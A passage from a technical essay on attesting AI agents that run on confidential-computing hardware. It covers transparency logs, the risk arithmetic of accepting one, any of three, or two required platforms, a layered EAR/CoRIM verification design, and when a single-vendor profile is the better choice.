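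The customer also needs to know that the firm hasn't prepared a build just for them. A public log to which the operator can only add entries can show this. The entries are usually arranged as a tree of hashes, so a short proof shows that an entry is present. For a log with a million entries, the proof needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. If the credential store rejects any measurement that isn't in the log, the firm can't use such a build without leaving a public record of it.

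A log can expose a bad build only if somebody reads the entries and investigates the unexpected ones. Independent monitors also have to compare copies of the log, in case the operator shows different lists to different people. *TMIF* (Laurie, 2026), an individual draft that expires on 5 December 2026, encourages this kind of outside scrutiny by having providers give evaluators security claims to try to disprove.

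Verifiers then need to find the right values. The IETF's draft *Concise Selector for Endorsements and Reference Values* defines a common query for requesting them from different suppliers. This would make it easier to support four platforms, but verifiers would still have to decide which suppliers to trust.

### The arithmetic of accepting several platforms

Accepting more platforms gives a dishonest firm more ways to cheat. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of being able to forge evidence from any one platform, and the chances are independent. If the credential store accepts any of three platforms, the attacker needs only one working forgery:

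1 - 0.9³ = 0.271, or 27.1%

If the store requires valid evidence from two particular platforms before it releases anything, the attacker has to forge both:

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%

The 10% figure is invented, and the independence of the two platforms is doubtful. TEE.fail affected both Intel and AMD machines. TDX evidence depends on SGX, so a customer who required both Intel technologies would gain very little. The two platforms may also share an operator, a verifier or a bug in the payment program.

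Suppose that half of each platform's 10% risk comes from a shared flaw that breaks all of them at once. The shared flaw has a probability of 5%, and each platform needs a separate risk of about 5.3% to bring its total to 10%. The chance of forging both is then:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053, or 5.3%

| Policy | Independent flaws | Half of the risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| Accept one platform | 10% | 10% |
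| Accept any of three | 27.1% | 19.2% |
| Require two together | 1% | 5.3% |

The shared flaw makes the two-platform rule about five times as likely to be defeated. It lowers the risk of accepting any of three platforms, because the platforms more often fail together, but that risk is still nearly twice the risk of accepting only one.

Requiring two platforms reduces reliability. If each platform independently has a 10% chance of being broken, there is a 19% chance that at least one of the two is broken, and payments have to stop once the customer learns of it. A customer who can use any one of three platforms has a sound alternative unless all three are broken, and the chance of that is 0.1%.

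The bookkeeping customer can get most of the benefits of both choices by supporting three platforms but accepting only the one the firm currently uses. If someone breaks that platform, the customer changes the setting to accept another, and the firm moves to it. A general profile makes the move easier and does not require anyone to accept all the hardware it covers.

### A layered design

The pieces described so far suggest a compromise, with vendor-specific evidence, general claims about the agent and a common result. For the payment program, it would work like this:

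1. The measured software writes a general token containing hashes of the model, system prompt, tool policy and supplier list.
2. It puts a hash of the token, its public key, the customer's nonce and a value from the connection into the report data. A 64-byte SHA-512 hash fits on all four platforms.
3. The chip signs its usual evidence, and a platform verifier checks it under the vendor's own profile, for example Intel's.
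4. Another verifier checks the agent token against reference values from the auditor.
5. A lead verifier combines the verdicts in an EAR, with separate entries for the platform, any GPU and the agent, and keeps the vendor's detailed fields.
6. The credential store requires an affirming grade for each aspect it cares about and rejects the result if one is missing.

The layered design saves work when there are many combinations of platform and agent. With four platforms and three kinds of agent, a separate profile for each combination would require twelve documents, while the layered design needs four for the platforms and three for the agents. With two platforms and one kind of agent, the layered design needs three documents instead of two, plus the common result format.

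Each layer also adds software that can fail. The program that writes the agent token, the platform checks, the lead verifier and the credential store must all be correct and interpret each other's fields the same way. A new version of any format has to be tested with all the others. The customer also has to run the verifiers or pay for them, and depends on several signing keys instead of one.

CoRIM is the furthest along of the layers, and the IETF adopted the profile for GPUs and other devices as a working-group draft on 30 October 2026. The agent layer is the furthest behind. The IETF's list from late November has no working-group draft for AI agents, though individuals keep proposing formats. Two drafts on AI inference appeared or changed on 25 and 26 November, and version 01 of Damodaran's PTV is dated 29 September. Anyone who builds the layered design now will have to choose an agent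 format that may not last.

### When one vendor's specification is the better choice

A specification for one vendor's hardware makes more sense if the firm runs a single kind of server and has no plans to change. It keeps the vendor's own precise fields, and it is quicker to write and easier to review. A small team that can thoroughly check only one verifier is probably safer using that one than using four it only partly understands.

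The same applies if the policy depends on a feature that other platforms lack. For example, a customer may require a hardware-signed record of the supplier list each time it changes. TDX's runtime registers provide one, but a general claim that SEV-SNP could also satisfy would have to be weaker.

Kostal and colleagues' draft is a good model for this case. It covers one processor technology, one GPU maker and one cloud, so it can settle matters that a general profile would leave open. For instance, it assumes that nobody adds a GPU after the check and that the GPUs do not share confidential data directly with each other. But because its result is an EAR, a customer who later adds AMD servers can keep the code that reads the overall status and grades, and write new rules only for AMD's fields. The bookkeeping firm, with one rented Intel server, could start the same way by using Intel's fields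 for the evidence and EAR for the verdict. The general layers would be worth building once a second platform or a second kind of agent was in use.
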